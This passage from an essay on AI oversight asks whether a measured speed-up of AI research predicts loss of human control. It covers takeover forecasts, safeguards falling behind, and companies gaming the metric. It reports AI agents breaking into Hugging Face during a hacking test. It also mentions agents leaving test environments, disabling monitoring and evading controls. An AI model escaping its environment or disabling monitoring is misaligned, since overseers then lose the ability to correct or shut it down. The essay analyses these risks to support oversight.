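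Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, Rodriguez reports, and thinks that AI would then probably take over. If "probably" means more than half, that implies a takeover risk above one in six from this route alone. thezvi considers a loss of control in 2027 realistic but unlikely.

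These forecasts provide much less evidence than three independent ones would, because all three people reacted to the same report and none had seen the redacted parts. The three may also be forecasting different events. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use "no longer in control" to mean human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Both meanings differ from losing the ability to correct or shut down AI systems.

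### Whether faster progress means less control

The second half of the calculation is the chance of losing control at a given pace of AI research. A faster pace raises that chance mainly because safeguards may not be ready in time.

Suppose a dangerous ability is 24 months away without any speedup from AI, and the safeguards against it need 18 months of work, which leaves six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of progress toward the ability but not the pace of safety work, the ability arrives after 12 months and the safeguards are six months late. If AI also doubles the pace of safety work, the safeguards take nine months and are ready with only three months to spare.

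Equal speed-ups may not be enough at higher multipliers, because some safety work doesn't get faster. A company may have to wait for a secure data centre or a new law. If six of the 18 months can't be shortened, the safeguards take 12 months at a speed-up of 2 and are ready just as the ability arrives. At a speed-up of 3 they take ten months, but the ability arrives after eight. Anyone estimating risk from a multiplier should therefore also ask for the speed-up in safety research and a list of the safeguards that AI can't speed up.

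People can also gain speed by giving up control. In an 80,000 Hours interview a year before METR's report, Cotra said that until developers have good ways to trust AI's work, they will have to choose between checking everything, which slows them down, and not checking, which gives AI systems the power to take over. Suppose a piece of research used to take ten days, and AI now does it in one, but a person needs another day to check it properly. The work goes five times as fast as before with the check, and ten times as fast without it. A jump in the multiplier from 5 to 10 could therefore come from better AI or from a decision to stop checking, and the second would be more alarming.

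### What forecasters expected to follow

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have unusually good records on general forecasting questions. Respondents estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

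The two groups' estimates moved closer together when they imagined AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, with medians of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI's success on day-long research tasks, since many already expected it by 2027.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. The survey covered four extreme events, chosen as broad signs of upheaval, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid or world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. For each event, the experts' median probability was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume that progress was three or ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

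If a threefold acceleration doubled everyone's estimate of the risk, someone who began at 0.4% would move to 0.8%, and someone who began at 18% to 36%. They would agree on how strong the evidence was but still disagree about whether to stop. The experts mostly assumed that AI progressing this fast would soon match human abilities in general. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

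The numbers deserve little weight because the survey had only 18 respondents, the experts were not representative of their field, and answers to some questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. Also, none of the four events is a loss of control. A pandemic could happen with AI fully under control, and AI systems could escape control without changing the world's energy use within a year. The survey also came out before the events of 2026, so repeating it with the same people would be more informative than the original.

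### Where the multiplier misleads

A multiplier can be low while people are already failing to restrain AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. An alarm based on the multiplier would not have warned anyone about the attack, because no company had reported runaway progress at the time, and Anthropic's public risk report in August said only that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2.

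Cotra regards the doubling at Anthropic as much more important news than that attack. This makes sense if her main worry is what much more capable AI could do, since the doubling suggests that such AI may arrive soon. But the attack is better evidence about safeguards, because it shows how they can fail with AI systems that people are still able to shut down. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 whose agents regularly break out of their test environments may be more dangerous than one with a multiplier of 2.5 whose agents don't.

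The multiplier can also stay low for reasons that don't make AI safer. A company that runs short of chips will progress slowly even if its models can already evade its controls. An outsider might steal such a model and run it without safeguards, in which case the original company's research pace would be irrelevant.

The multiplier can also be high while the risk is fairly low, if safety research keeps up, if most of the gains are in narrow abilities that don't help AI to escape or resist people, or if the company tests each model thoroughly before using it for research. The same multiplier is also less worrying when the models are weak. Doubling the pace of research in 2022 would have led to a somewhat better chatbot sooner, while in 2026 it brings forward systems that might replace the researchers.

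Because there are no past losses of control, we can't measure how often the multiplier would have given a correct warning. We could instead test it against less serious events, such as agents leaving their test environments, disabling monitoring or using computers without permission. If these became more common at several companies as the multiplier rose, that would support using the multiplier as a stand-in for the risk.

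Such a test would have to allow for how much companies use AI. If a company's incidents rise from 4 to 20 a quarter while its agents work ten times as many hours, the rate per hour has halved, although the total has risen fivefold. The total matters as well as the rate, because a single serious failure might be enough to cause a loss of control. Companies would also need to record and disclose incidents in the same way. Otherwise the company that looks hardest for incidents will appear the most dangerous.

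### When a company is judged by the number

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The multiplier is particularly vulnerable to this because calculating it involves so many choices. METR's reasonable alternative analyses of Anthropic's benchmark scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9. If a multiplier above 2 triggered delays or outside reviews, a company could probably find a defensible analysis that put it below 2, for example by choosing a later baseline or crediting more of the acceleration to new staff.

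Companies may also want the number to be high. Fast progress attracts investors and researchers, and Anthropic declared its threshold met in a filing for investors. If companies began to compete on the multiplier, publishing it could encourage the race it was meant to warn about. An outsider who sees only the final number can't tell which pressure was stronger.

A company under pressure to keep its number below a threshold can change what it does as well as what it reports. If it slows down research, the threshold has worked. But it could also move effort from abilities the index covers to ones it doesn't, or use a new model heavily for research while delaying the tests that would add the model's score to the trend. Either would lower the measured pace without changing the real one. If regulators judged companies by the ratio of safety progress to overall progress, a company could relabel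 some of its other work as safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which makes it both safer and more useful.

The simplest protection is for outside assessors to settle the whole method, not just the baseline, before they see the scores. They should also use the multiplier to decide how closely to examine a company before anyone uses it to decide on a penalty. A company has less reason to hide a multiplier of 2 if it expects more questions than if it expects its next model to be blocked.
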